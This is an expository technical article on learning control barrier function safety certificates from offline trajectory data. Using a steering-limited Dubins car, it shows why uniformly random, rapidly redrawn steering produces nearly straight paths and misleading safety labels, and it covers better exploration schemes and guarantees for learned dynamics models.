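# Learning safety certificates from offline trajectory data: what random control inputs do and do not guarantee

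## Safe sets, barrier functions and offline data

In control engineering, a safety certificate is a function, together with a proof about it, which shows that a machine such as a robot, aircraft or car can indefinitely avoid a set of dangerous states, like contact with an obstacle. One common kind of certificate uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is non-negative on a chosen safe set. A controller that limits how fast this number falls keeps the machine inside the set.

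Engineers build such functions by hand for simple machines. For machines with few state variables, they can also compute the largest possible safe set numerically using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Most versions of this method suffer from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the computation required grows very rapidly with the number of variables (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*). Researchers have therefore turned to neural networks. Increasingly, they train these on a fixed set of recordings, because testing a half-trained controller on a real vehicle is expensive and may be dangerous. In some of the recordings, the machine received random commands. The guarantees of a barrier function trained this way depend on a few definitions, most of which predate the neural networks.

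### A car that can only steer

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, present a method for learning barrier functions from recordings, and one of their test problems is small enough to work through by hand. A car drives in the plane at a constant speed of 0.6 units per second. It cannot brake. Its state x consists of two position coordinates, p₁ and p₂, and a heading angle φ. Its only control, u, is the steering rate, which lies between −1 and 1 radian per second. With a dot for the rate of change over time, the car obeys

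ṗ₁ = 0.6 cos φ, ṗ₂ = 0.6 sin φ, φ̇ = u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

A round obstacle of radius 0.2 sits at the origin.

Control theorists call this vehicle a Dubins car. Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, use the same model for a real boat that runs efficiently only in a narrow range of speeds. A Dubins car's minimum turning radius is its speed divided by its maximum steering rate. For the example car, that is 0.6, three times the radius of the obstacle.

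The car's equations are control-affine, meaning that they have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The drift f(x) is how the state changes when the control is zero, and g(x) determines how the control acts on each state variable. For the car, f is (0.6 cos φ, 0.6 sin φ, 0) and g is (0, 0, 1). The continuous-time theory below assumes this form and also that f and g are locally Lipschitz, meaning that they do not change arbitrarily fast between neighbouring states.

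The failure set contains the states that the system must never reach. Tayal and colleagues describe it with a margin function ℓ(x), which equals the car's distance from the origin minus 0.2 and is negative exactly when the car is inside the obstacle.

### States with no way out

Suppose that the car is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle from a distance d. Its best chance is to turn as hard as it can, say to the left. It then follows a circle of radius 0.6 whose centre lies 0.6 to its left, at right angles to its heading. By Pythagoras, that point is √(d² + 0.6²) away from the centre of the obstacle. The circle clears the obstacle if the two centres are at least 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 apart, so the car escapes if

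d ≥ √(0.8² − 0.6²) = √0.28 ≈ 0.53.

A car that starts its turn at exactly this distance grazes the obstacle. It reaches the closest point after turning about 41 degrees (0.72 radians), the angle whose cosine is 0.6/0.8. At 1 radian per second, this takes 0.72 seconds.

A car on this heading will crash if it starts any closer. All its possible paths start out between the full left turn and the full right turn, and the obstacle now overlaps both turning circles and blocks the gap between them. At d = 0.4, the car is still 0.2 away from the obstacle, but it hits after 0.33 seconds if it drives straight and after 0.35 seconds if it steers fully.

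Roboticists have long called such states inevitable collision states, which *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) credits Fraichard and Asama with introducing. Removing these states and the failure set from the state space leaves the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which some admissible control (one within the control limits) keeps the system out of the failure set forever. The kernel is usually smaller than the set of states the task permits, because the permitted set generally contains states from which no admissible control can keep the system inside it, as *SafeSpace* (2026) notes.

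The kernel also depends on the control limits. If wear cut the car's maximum steering rate from 1 to 0.9, its tightest circle would grow to 0.67 and its head-on escape distance to 0.55. A safe set computed for the new car would then include states from which the worn car could not avoid a crash. The obstacle's shape matters too. Trende and Ögren prove that for a straight wall, the kernel consists exactly of the states from which turning at the maximum rate, left or right, brings the vehicle parallel to the wall before it hits. The example car needs 0.6 of clearance when driving straight at a wall, compared with 0.33 from the edge of the round obstacle.

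### The barrier condition and the invariance theorem

A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the system never leaves the set after starting in it. Safety proofs aim to establish this property. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who in the 1940s gave a necessary and sufficient condition for systems without controls. If h is a smooth function whose gradient is non-zero on the boundary of the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0, then that set is forward invariant if and only if h is not decreasing at any boundary point as the system moves.

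The control barrier function (CBF) carries this over to systems that someone can steer. Let C be the set where h(x) ≥ 0, let D be a domain that contains C, and let U be the set of admissible controls. A continuously differentiable h is a CBF on D if

the largest value of ḣ(x, u) over all u in U is at least −α(h(x)), for every x in D.

Here ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) is the rate at which h changes when the system is at x and applies u. The function α is strictly increasing and zero at zero, and is usually α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The inequality ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) is the barrier condition. It allows h to fall quickly deep inside the set but more slowly near the edge. With the linear choice of α, a positive h can shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero. Earlier definitions required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs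 for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relaxed this requirement because it is too strict in the interior. With a barrier based on distance, for example, it would never let the car move closer to the obstacle.

Let h be a CBF on D whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of C. By the invariance theorem, any Lipschitz continuous controller that chooses, at each state, an admissible control satisfying the barrier condition makes C forward invariant. If C contains no failure states, a system that starts in C and follows such a controller never fails. When D extends beyond C, these controllers also draw the system back towards C after noise has pushed it out.

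Two phrases in the definition matter most, "for every x in D" and "over all u in U". The margin function ℓ shows why. It is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside, as expected of a barrier, but it fails the barrier condition when the car heads straight for the centre. There ℓ falls at 0.6 per second whatever the steering rate, because steering changes the heading first and the distance only later. At the obstacle's edge the condition requires a rate of at least zero, which no admissible control can achieve. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) works through the same failure for two aircraft that meet head-on. Neither can stop or turn sharply, so by the time they are close it may be too late to avoid a collision. The condition does hold for ℓ at many states, such as those where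 the car is driving away from the obstacle, but the definition requires it to hold at every state in D.

A barrier that works has to include the escape manoeuvre. Lee (2026), in *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions*, measures from the centre of the vehicle's turning circle instead of from the vehicle. For the example car and a left turn,

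h(x) = (distance from the centre of the left turning circle to the origin) − 0.8.

While the car steers fully left, the centre of its turning circle stays fixed, so ḣ = 0, which is at least −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0. This holds at every state in C and uses only a steering rate that the car has, so C is forward invariant under a constant full left turn. However, on the part of the boundary where the obstacle lies ahead, u = 1 is the only control that satisfies the condition. Some writers exclude such cases. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), for example, uses a strict inequality in the definition to secure a Lipschitz continuous controller.

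The certified set is also smaller than it could be. A car 0.25 from the origin and pointing directly away from it can safely drive straight on, but h is −0.15 because a full left turn would bring the car round into the obstacle. Choi and colleagues note that the safe set of a valid CBF always lies inside the viability kernel, so it may exclude states from which the car could stay safe, but it never includes a state from which failure is inevitable.

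Recorded data comes in time steps, and for these the barrier condition takes another form. If x⁺ is the state one step after x, a discrete-time CBF must offer, at every x in C, some admissible control with

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If the controller satisfies this at every step, then after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it stays non-negative. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the result in this form. Checking only the boundary, as in Nagumo's theorem, is not enough here, because a system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the boundary without landing on it.

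### The safety filter

Most controllers serve some purpose other than safety, such as reaching a goal. A safety filter takes the control that such a controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_ref is the proposed control. The objective is quadratic and, because the system is control-affine, the constraint is linear in u. With linear control limits this makes the problem a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times per second.

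Suppose the reference command drives the example car straight at the obstacle (u_ref = 0), and the filter uses the left-turn barrier with α(h) = h. At a distance of 1.2, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 0.8 it raises the steering rate to 0.58, and at 0.53 it raises it to the maximum of 1.

The program has a solution at every state of D if h is a CBF for the actual control limits, as Squires and colleagues stress. If h is not, the program can become infeasible, which tends to happen when the filter is needed most. With ℓ as the barrier, the car would approach the obstacle head-on until no steering rate satisfied the constraint.

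### Offline data and three different claims

An offline dataset is a fixed collection of triples (x, u, x⁺), each recording a state, the control applied there and the state one time step later. Whoever trains a model on it cannot try other controls. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the controls during recording. It may have been a human driver or an older controller. It may also have been a random number generator, as in the recordings Tayal and colleagues made for the example car. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, allow for the policy being unknown.

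The invariance theorem requires at least one suitable control at every state, but each triple shows the effect of only one control at one state. If the recorded control satisfies the barrier condition for a proposed h, the condition is met at that state. If it does not, another control might still satisfy it. The triples provide no information about the states between the recorded ones without further assumptions, which proof methods have to supply.

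The weakest claim about a recorded state is that it was not a failure. This means ℓ(x) ≥ 0 and takes a single measurement to check, but it does not show that the state was safe. The car at 0.4, pointing at the obstacle, passes this test a third of a second before it crashes. Labelling states by the outcome of the whole recording can cause the opposite error, marking safe states as unsafe. If a car with random steering sets out towards the obstacle from a distance of 1 and hits it, its starting state is labelled unsafe, although that state was well inside the viability kernel and a competent driver would have turned away.

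To say that a controller was safe in tests is to report an empirical safety rate, the share of test episodes without a violation, for the starting states that the testers happened to choose. This rate may reveal little about why the controller was safe, including whether its safety had been proved. In simulations, Trende and Ögren ran four barrier-based controllers 500 times each against a moving obstacle. Three of the four never collided as long as the obstacle was slower than the vehicle. Two of these three used Trende and Ögren's own wall-based barriers, for which a theorem predicts the result. The third used a conventional distance-based barrier, which respects steering limits only if its parameters are tuned well.

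The strongest claim is that a set is forward invariant. This claim covers every state in the set, including those that no test visited, but it holds only under the assumed equations of motion, control limits and region D. A barrier function with a proof of forward invariance is a certificate. A neural network trained to behave like a CBF, but without the proof, is a barrier candidate, however well it performs. Tabbara and Sibai acknowledge that learned filters lack the guarantees of formally verified ones, and Tayal and colleagues write that their own learned barrier "is not a formally verified certificate".

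## What random control inputs put into a dataset

Tayal and colleagues simulated the example car from 1,500 starting states, drawn uniformly from a box in which each position coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and the heading can take any value. Each simulation ran for 500 steps of 0.01 seconds, and at every step they drew a new steering rate uniformly between −1 and 1. They say this ensures "diverse system trajectories". The starting states are diverse, but the steering adds little variety because a hundred random commands per second largely cancel out.

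### Why the recorded paths are nearly straight

In one step of length δ, a steering rate u changes the heading by δu. A uniform draw between −1 and 1 has mean zero and variance 1/3, so the variance of this change is δ²/3. The draws are independent, which means that their variances add up. A recording of duration T has T/δ steps, so its total heading change has a standard deviation of

√(T/δ × δ²/3) = √(Tδ/3).

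With T = 5 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 0.13 radians, or about 7 degrees. Under constant full steering, the car would turn 286 degrees in the same time.

The hardest head-on escape requires a 41-degree turn in 0.72 seconds. Over that time, the heading change from random steering has a standard deviation of about 3 degrees. Turning 41 degrees would require random draws of almost exactly the maximum turn rate 72 times in a row. Even over the full five seconds, the chance that any of the 1,500 recordings contains a net turn of 41 degrees is well below one in a thousand.

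The small heading changes also move the car sideways. For small angles, its sideways speed is 0.6 times the heading change, and integrating this gives a sideways displacement with a standard deviation of 0.2√(δT³). After five seconds and 3 units of travel, the car is typically about 0.22 units from its initial line of travel. The dataset therefore consists of 1,500 nearly straight trajectories that differ mainly in their starting positions and headings. Neighbouring samples on a trajectory are only 0.006 units apart and have almost the same heading, so the dataset contains far fewer distinct situations than transitions.

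Other systems that add up their inputs over time behave similarly. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that uncorrelated noise in these systems produces more actions that undo earlier progress than correlated noise does. It therefore covers less of the state space. The car adds up its steering twice, first into a heading and then into a position.

Recording at a higher rate makes the paths straighter still. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the dataset would be ten times larger, but the standard deviation of the heading change after five seconds would fall to 2.3 degrees. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) proves a general version of this result for controls that a random policy draws at discrete times and holds constant in between. As the time step shrinks, the system's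 behaviour converges to that of a system whose dynamics are averaged over the policy. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the error shrinks in proportion to the step. The car's average steering rate is zero, so in the limit it drives straight ahead.

*Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) gives an example of how short time steps can prevent random inputs from exploring. A point moves left or right at speed 1 for two seconds, choosing its direction at random at each step. It earns a reward only if it finishes at least 1 unit from where it began. This happens in about 4% of attempts when the two seconds are divided into 20 steps, but only about once in a trillion attempts with 200 steps.

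### What single transitions contain

The individual transitions are more varied than the paths. Each one pairs a state with a steering rate drawn uniformly from the allowed range, independently of the state. The behaviour policy's support therefore includes every admissible control at every state the car visits. A method that can join transitions from different recordings might construct a turn that no single recording contains.

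*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) offers some evidence that this can work. The test vehicle was a similar car that moved at 1 metre per second and could steer at −1.25, 0 or 1.25 radians per second. The researchers recorded 2,000 trajectories, picking one of these steering rates at random every 0.05 seconds. By the same calculation, the heading change over one second has a standard deviation of about 13 degrees, so these paths were also fairly straight. From camera images and headings, the researchers trained a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, and used it to learn a safety policy. The policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states for which an exact solution shows that avoidance is possible.

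A second run omitted right turns from the data. The system then classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the obstacle. The learned safe set was too small, because the car could still turn right.

### Leaving the box

The example car travels 3 units in five seconds, but the diagonal of the box is only 2.83 units long. A nearly straight path of 3 units does not fit inside, so practically every recording reaches the edge. If we ignore the obstacle, a straight path from a random start reaches the edge after 0.95 units on average, which takes 1.6 seconds.

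Tayal and colleagues do not say what the simulator did at that point. If it kept running, about two-thirds of the recorded states lie outside the box. If it stopped, the dataset contains roughly 240,000 transitions instead of the 750,000 that 1,500 full recordings would produce. Their list of training settings gives the dataset size as 75,000, without explanation. They also do not say whether a recording continued after a collision.

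Other papers state their rule for ending a trajectory. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* uses 2,000 trajectories, each of which ended after 100 steps or when the car left its box. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes the same rule for 4,000 trajectories of a vehicle with random starts and controls.

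The rule matters because a learner could mistake an early end for a failure. If it treated the edge of the box as an obstacle, it would mark many harmless states as dangerous. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids a similar mistake by recording time-limit cut-offs separately from true failures.

### What the outcome of a recording proves

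Suppose the car drives for some time without hitting anything. If its dynamics are deterministic, the same controls applied from the same state would produce the same path again. The recording therefore proves that a safe sequence of controls exists for at least that long, even though the controls were random. Wang and Zhang call such a stretch a witness. If the dynamics are noisy, the recording doesn't prove this, because the car may have avoided a collision by chance.

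A witness covers only its own duration, and a car that cannot avoid a crash still stays safe for a while before it. For this car, a witness longer than 0.72 seconds is enough to prove that a state belongs to the viability kernel. From an inevitable collision state, the car can stay out of the obstacle for at most that long, the time it takes to reach the obstacle from the furthest such state while turning at its full rate. Calculating this limit requires the car's equations and the obstacle's shape, which a learner with only the recordings does not have. A heavier or slower-turning vehicle would need longer witnesses.

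A collision proves much less, because a state is doomed only if every admissible sequence of controls leads to failure. In the earlier example, the car starts at a distance of 1 and heads straight towards the obstacle. To miss it, the car must be about 0.2 units to one side on arrival. Under random steering, its sideways displacement at that point has a standard deviation of only 0.043, so it misses about three times in a million. But a constant steering rate of 0.25, a quarter of the maximum, is enough to escape, and the car would still escape if it waited three-quarters of a second and then turned at full rate.

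Most collisions in this dataset are misleading in this way. For any fixed heading, the starts from which a straight path hits the obstacle form a strip 0.4 units wide that runs from the obstacle back to the edge of the box. The strip is about 0.96 units long on average, so it covers just under 10% of the box, or about 145 of the 1,500 starts.

Far fewer of these starts are inevitable collision states. Let β be the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the obstacle's centre, and let d be the distance to that centre. For an obstacle ahead of the car (β up to 90 degrees), the escape condition from the head-on case becomes

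d² + 1.2 d sin β ≥ 0.28.

Integrating over the box shows that about 2% of all states outside the obstacle violate this condition, which corresponds to roughly 30 starts. In nearly four out of five of the collisions, then, the car could still have escaped when the recording began. (Another 47 or so starts lie inside the obstacle itself, because the starting positions cover the whole box.)

Labelling each start by its outcome would therefore produce an unsafe region that extends behind the obstacle to the edge of the box. This is the unsafe region for a car that barely steers. Tayal and colleagues note that a barrier fitted only to the recorded controls reflects the safety of the behaviour policy, and their training method tries to correct for this. Collecting more recordings of the same kind would make the region's boundary more precise, but the region would still extend behind the obstacle.

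### Steering that produces real turns

The simplest remedy is to draw steering rates less often. If the car keeps each rate for a time H, H replaces δ in the formula and the standard deviation of the heading change becomes √(TH/3). Holding each rate for 0.5 seconds gives a standard deviation of about 52 degrees after five seconds, seven times as much as before. The recorder can still store a transition every 0.01 seconds.

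*Actor-Critic with variable time discretization via sustained actions* (2023) makes the same comparison for general systems over short intervals. To keep the amount of exploration constant, it makes actions less variable when they are held for longer. The example car cannot do the opposite and make its commands variable enough to offset shorter holds. To spread the headings by 52 degrees with a new command every 0.01 seconds, it would need a steering range seven times as wide as its own.

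In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that when the car took a new random action at every step, no run in the data reached the top, and the offline learning algorithm failed. When the car held each random action for eight steps, about 6% of runs reached the top, which was enough for the algorithm to learn from.

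Very long holds limit the variety of paths in a dataset. If the example car kept one random rate for a whole recording, it would miss the obstacle in 75% of head-on starts from a distance of 1.0. But every path would be a single arc, so no recording would contain a left turn followed by a right turn. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that repeating actions speeds up exploration, but that long repetitions may prevent a system from covering its whole state space.

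The steering can also drift gradually, so that each command resembles the last. A common choice is Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a random process that is constantly pulled back towards zero. If its values stay correlated for about 0.25 seconds and have the same variance as the uniform draws, it spreads the headings by about 51 degrees after five seconds, ignoring any clipping to the steering limits. Unlike independent draws, it keeps its effect when the time step shrinks, as *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) explains.

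Coloured noise makes correlation over time adjustable. White noise has none, pink noise has some, and red noise has a lot. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated robot arm with each type of noise alone, for 100 episodes of 50 steps. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red, although the individual commands had the same distribution in all three cases. The movements also became smoother. Jerky commands cause vibration and wear on real hardware, and a measure of jerk in the commands fell from 2.35 to 0.12.

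Which random noise covers a space best depends on the size of the space relative to the movements. López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, generated 1,000 random paths in a square for each of several noise colours. White noise kept the paths near the centre, while red noise moved them further but often left them stuck at the edges. Noise ranging from halfway between white and pink to fully pink spread the paths best. López and colleagues add that white noise would suit a smaller square and red noise a larger one.

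Wider exploration also does not guarantee a better policy. When López and Cruz trained robots on four manipulation tasks, 37 of 48 coloured-noise schemes led to significantly faster learning than white noise overall, but none led to significantly better final performance. On one task, picking up a block and placing it, 15 of the 48 schemes led to slower learning. These robots also collected new data as they learned, so the results apply only loosely to a fixed dataset, and López and Cruz did not train a barrier.

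### Steering at the limits and starting near the obstacle

Even with long holds, uniform draws rarely come close to the maximum turn rate, which the hardest escapes require. A recorder can instead choose randomly between full left and full right, which triples the variance of each command from 1/3 to 1. The table compares four ways of steering the example car. The angles are standard deviations of the heading change, and the last column gives the share of recordings that begin with the full 0.72-second turn in either direction.

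| Steering command | After 5 s | After 0.72 s | Starts with the full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, new every 0.01 s | 7° | 3° | practically never |
| Uniform, new every 0.5 s | 52° | 18° | practically never |
| Full left or right, new every 0.01 s | 13° | 5° | practically never |
| Full left or right, new every 0.5 s | 91° | 31° | 1 in 2 |

Only the last scheme regularly records the escape manoeuvre, because the manoeuvre then requires just two equal choices in a row. With a new choice every 0.01 seconds, it would require 72 in a row.

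Holding commands, however, means that the control is no longer independent of the state, as it is when the car draws a new rate at every step. A car that has just turned left is probably still steering left, so some combinations of state and control become rare. Using only the limits also leaves out gentle steering and driving straight. A mixture of several schemes reduces both problems.

Starting states matter as well, because a turn helps only if the car makes it in a region where the model needs data. In one car experiment in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), most of the data came from expert trajectories that never entered the failure set, with a few random ones added. Few samples came from the unsafe region, and the learned model made overly optimistic predictions near the boundary where the car had to act.

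Wang and Zhang combine several of these remedies. Their car drives at speed 1 past an obstacle of radius 0.8, with steering rates between −1 and 1 and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. They mix uniformly drawn starting states with others near the obstacle, and draw steering rates either uniformly or at the limits. The dataset has 200,000 transitions, in trajectories of at most 64 steps.

The hardest head-on escape for this car is a full turn of 56 degrees, which takes 0.98 seconds, or about ten control intervals. If the car picks full left or full right again at each interval, about one trajectory in 500 begins with the same choice ten times in a row. A dataset of this size contains at least 3,125 trajectories, so several such turns would probably occur if all of them used the limits. If the car instead holds its choice, every trajectory at a limit begins with the full turn. Wang and Zhang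 do not specify which they did. In both cases, the longer interval alone makes the turn far more likely than in the dataset with 0.01-second steps. Wang and Zhang did not train their method on data without these features, so their results do not show how much each one contributes.

Engineers can also design the inputs instead of drawing them at random. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026) divide the state space into a grid and train an agent to choose inputs that take the system into new cells. The agent also earns a smaller bonus for returning to cells it has seldom visited, and its inputs never exceed a fixed limit. On two simulated systems, a mass on a nonlinear spring and an electrical-type oscillator, the agent covered the space better overall than three conventional kinds of test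 signal with the same limit.

This approach requires a model of the system before the main recording starts, because the agent practises on that model. Witmeur and colleagues gave the agent the exact equations so that they could test the input design on its own. They suggest that in practice engineers would first fit a rough model to data from a preliminary experiment. The quality of the final dataset would then depend partly on how well that first experiment excited the system.

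## What random inputs guarantee about a learned model of the dynamics

Random steering hardly turns the example car, but the recordings can still show how the car responds to steering. If engineers know the equations of motion except for some parameters, they can fit those parameters to the recordings and then calculate turns the car never made.

Suppose the heading is known to change by δbu in each step of length δ, but the steering gain b, whose true value is 1, is unknown. Suppose also that full steering changes the heading by 0.01 radians per step, and that independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.001 radians also change it at every step. A least-squares fit to T transitions then estimates b with a standard error of about 0.17/√T, which is 0.8% after one recording of 500 steps and 0.04% after 240,000 transitions. With the second estimate, the predicted angle of the hardest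 head-on escape, 41 degrees, is typically off by about 0.015 degrees.

### Persistent excitation in linear systems

Control engineers call an input sequence persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal everything about how a linear system behaves. To test this, they cut the sequence into overlapping windows of length L and make each window a column of a matrix. The sequence is persistently exciting of order L if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent. A constant input fails for any L above 1, because all the columns are the same. If the car steered fully left throughout a recording, nobody could tell whether it turned because of the steering or because of a built-in pull to the left.

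Independent draws from a continuous distribution pass the test with probability one once the matrix has as many columns as rows, which takes 2L − 1 draws for a single input. The rows of the square matrix are dependent only if its determinant is zero. The determinant is a non-zero polynomial in the draws, so it equals zero with probability zero.

This property is useful because of Willems' fundamental lemma, which Jan Willems and colleagues published in 2005. The lemma applies to a noise-free linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu that is controllable, meaning that inputs can take it from any state to any other. If the system has n state variables and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L, then every trajectory of length L that the system can produce is a weighted sum of windows from the recording, so the recording can replace the model. In the special case of order n + 1, the recorded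 states and inputs determine A and B uniquely. Bisoffi, De Persis and Tesi (2020) use this case in *Controller design for robust invariance from noisy data* to explain the value of rich data.

The car's heading alone is such a system, with one state variable. By the lemma, about 150 random steering commands (a second and a half of driving) are enough to reconstruct the full 72-step turn from windows in which the car barely turns.

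Noise makes the learned model approximate. For linear systems with independent random inputs, the least-squares error falls in proportion to 1/√T, as in the steering example, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

### Nonlinear systems with known features

The car's position depends on the cosine and sine of its heading, so the whole car is not linear. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, extend the 1/√T rate to a large class of nonlinear systems of the form

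x⁺ = Θψ(x, u) + w,

where ψ is a list of known functions called features, Θ is an unknown matrix of coefficients and w is random noise. For the car, the features are p₁, p₂, φ, cos φ, sin φ and u. A pendulum of unknown mass and length also has this form, as does a drone of unknown mass and inertia. So does a neural network in which only the last layer is fitted, provided that the true dynamics are exactly some combination of its fixed features.

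The proof rests on a small-ball condition, a probabilistic version of persistent excitation. In the form that Musavi and colleagues establish, there are positive numbers s and p such that, for every list of weights v of length 1 and every time t,

P( |v·ψ(xₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁)| ≥ s, given the history up to time t ) ≥ p.

Whatever the history, any weighted sum of the features has probability at least p of being clearly different from zero at the next step. Every combination of coefficients therefore keeps affecting the data.

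Let n be the number of state variables, m the number of features, M an upper bound on the length of the feature vector, and κ a measure of the size of the noise. Once T is large enough, the least-squares estimate satisfies

‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ ≤ (90κ/p) √[ (n + log(1/q) + m log(10M²/(ps²))) / (Ts²) ]

with probability at least 1 − 3q, for any q between 0 and 1/3. The required T does not depend on the accuracy wanted.

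The rate is the same for all these systems, but the constants can differ greatly. In a single car recording that starts along the p₁ axis, cos φ stays close to 1 while sin φ is typically about 0.09, so the data determine the coefficient of sin φ roughly 11 times less precisely than that of cos φ. Starting the recordings at random headings removes this imbalance. Musavi and colleagues prove that s and p exist but give no general formula for them, so engineers have to estimate them to calculate an error from the bound.

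The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- **Features.** They must be known, linearly independent and real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents each feature near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify, but functions with kinks or jumps do not.
- **Noise and inputs.** Both must be bounded, independent over time, zero on average and variable in every direction. Neither may be purely discrete.
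- **Stability.** Bounded noise and inputs must keep the state bounded. A known analytic controller may provide this stability, with random noise added to its commands.

Steering drawn uniformly at random satisfies the condition on inputs, but a random choice between full left and full right does not, although it produces far more turns. If the data contain only u = 1 and u = −1, then u and u³ are always equal, and fitting a model cannot determine which of them moves the car. Mixing in some uniform draws solves this problem. The theorem also does not cover commands held for many steps, because they are not independent from one step to the next.

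The example car does not satisfy the stability condition either, since it drives away at 0.6 units per second and never returns. The theorem covers one long trajectory, whereas the car's dataset stays within a bounded region because the car is restarted 1,500 times. The direct calculation for b does not need stability, but it assumes the heading equation is correct.

*Non-asymptotic and Accurate Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Sattar and Oymak, 2020) proves a similar result for models whose parameters do not enter linearly. The error falls as √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is roughly the number of effectively independent samples in the trajectory. The result requires the effect of the system's starting state to decay exponentially fast. The expected loss must also slope down towards the true parameters throughout some neighbourhood of them, and training must start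 inside that neighbourhood. Sattar and Oymak show that the condition on the loss holds for certain one-layer models, but for a general deep network it is an assumption that is hard to check.

Random inputs can be enough to learn the model but use samples inefficiently. In a pendulum simulation by Musavi and colleagues, least squares with random inputs needed about 160,000 samples to reach a relative error of 10⁻⁴, while an active method that planned its inputs needed about 41,000. Set-membership estimation, which keeps every Θ that could have produced the data given a known noise bound, needed about 3,500 samples with random inputs, but took 187 seconds instead of 12. Its set is certain to contain the true Θ if the noise bound is correct, which makes it particularly useful for safety proofs.

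### Why random inputs can miss part of the dynamics

If the weights are not all zero, a weighted sum of the features cannot be zero everywhere, because the features are linearly independent. Because the sum is also analytic, it can be zero only on a set without volume, such as a curve in a plane. Noise that is not purely discrete cannot land on such a set every time, so the expected square of the sum is positive at every state. The possible states and weights form closed and bounded sets, so one positive lower bound works for all of them. A standard inequality then turns this bound into the probability p.

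A feature that is not analytic can be exactly zero throughout a region. While the state stays in that region, the data contain no information about the feature's coefficient (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*).

*Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees* (Mania, Jordan and Recht, 2020) gives an example with a d-dimensional state that starts at zero. While the state's length is at most 1.5, the system halves the state at each step and adds the input, whose length is at most 1. Beyond 1.5, the system multiplies the state by an unknown matrix instead of halving it. A constant input of length 1 gives states of length 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the state enters the unknown region on the third step. Random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so random inputs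 keep the state's length near 1.15. The chance that successive inputs align closely enough to push the state past 1.5 shrinks exponentially with d.

Something similar can happen with a single input if the system reacts slowly. Suppose the example car's actual turn rate lags behind its steering command by a quarter of a second, and the tyres start to slip at turn rates above 0.9. With a new uniform command every 0.01 seconds, the actual turn rate has a standard deviation of only 0.08. The tyres would slip only at a deviation 11 times as large, so the recordings would not show any slipping. A constant full-left command would make the tyres slip after 0.58 seconds, which is less than the 0.72 seconds that the hardest head-on escape takes for the car without a lag. The model would therefore be wrong in the manoeuvre that matters most for safety.

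Random inputs can fail to reveal an unknown parameter even when the dynamics are smooth. Musavi and colleagues construct a system with one state variable, x⁺ = a f(x − 4) + bu + w, where f(z) is e^(−1/z²) for positive z and zero otherwise. This function is infinitely differentiable but not analytic at zero. The inputs lie between −2 and 2 and the noise between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at zero never exceeds 3. The term a f(x − 4) is therefore always zero, so the unknown a never affects the data and its estimate never improves.

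In this example, however, no other inputs within the same limits would reveal a, because none can push the state past 3. The value of a would also be irrelevant to a controller with those limits, unless it started from a higher state. Mania and colleagues' example is more worrying for safety, because a deployed controller could easily enter the region that random inputs miss. Musavi and colleagues also describe a version with unbounded Gaussian noise, in which random inputs can reach the informative region, but with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables.

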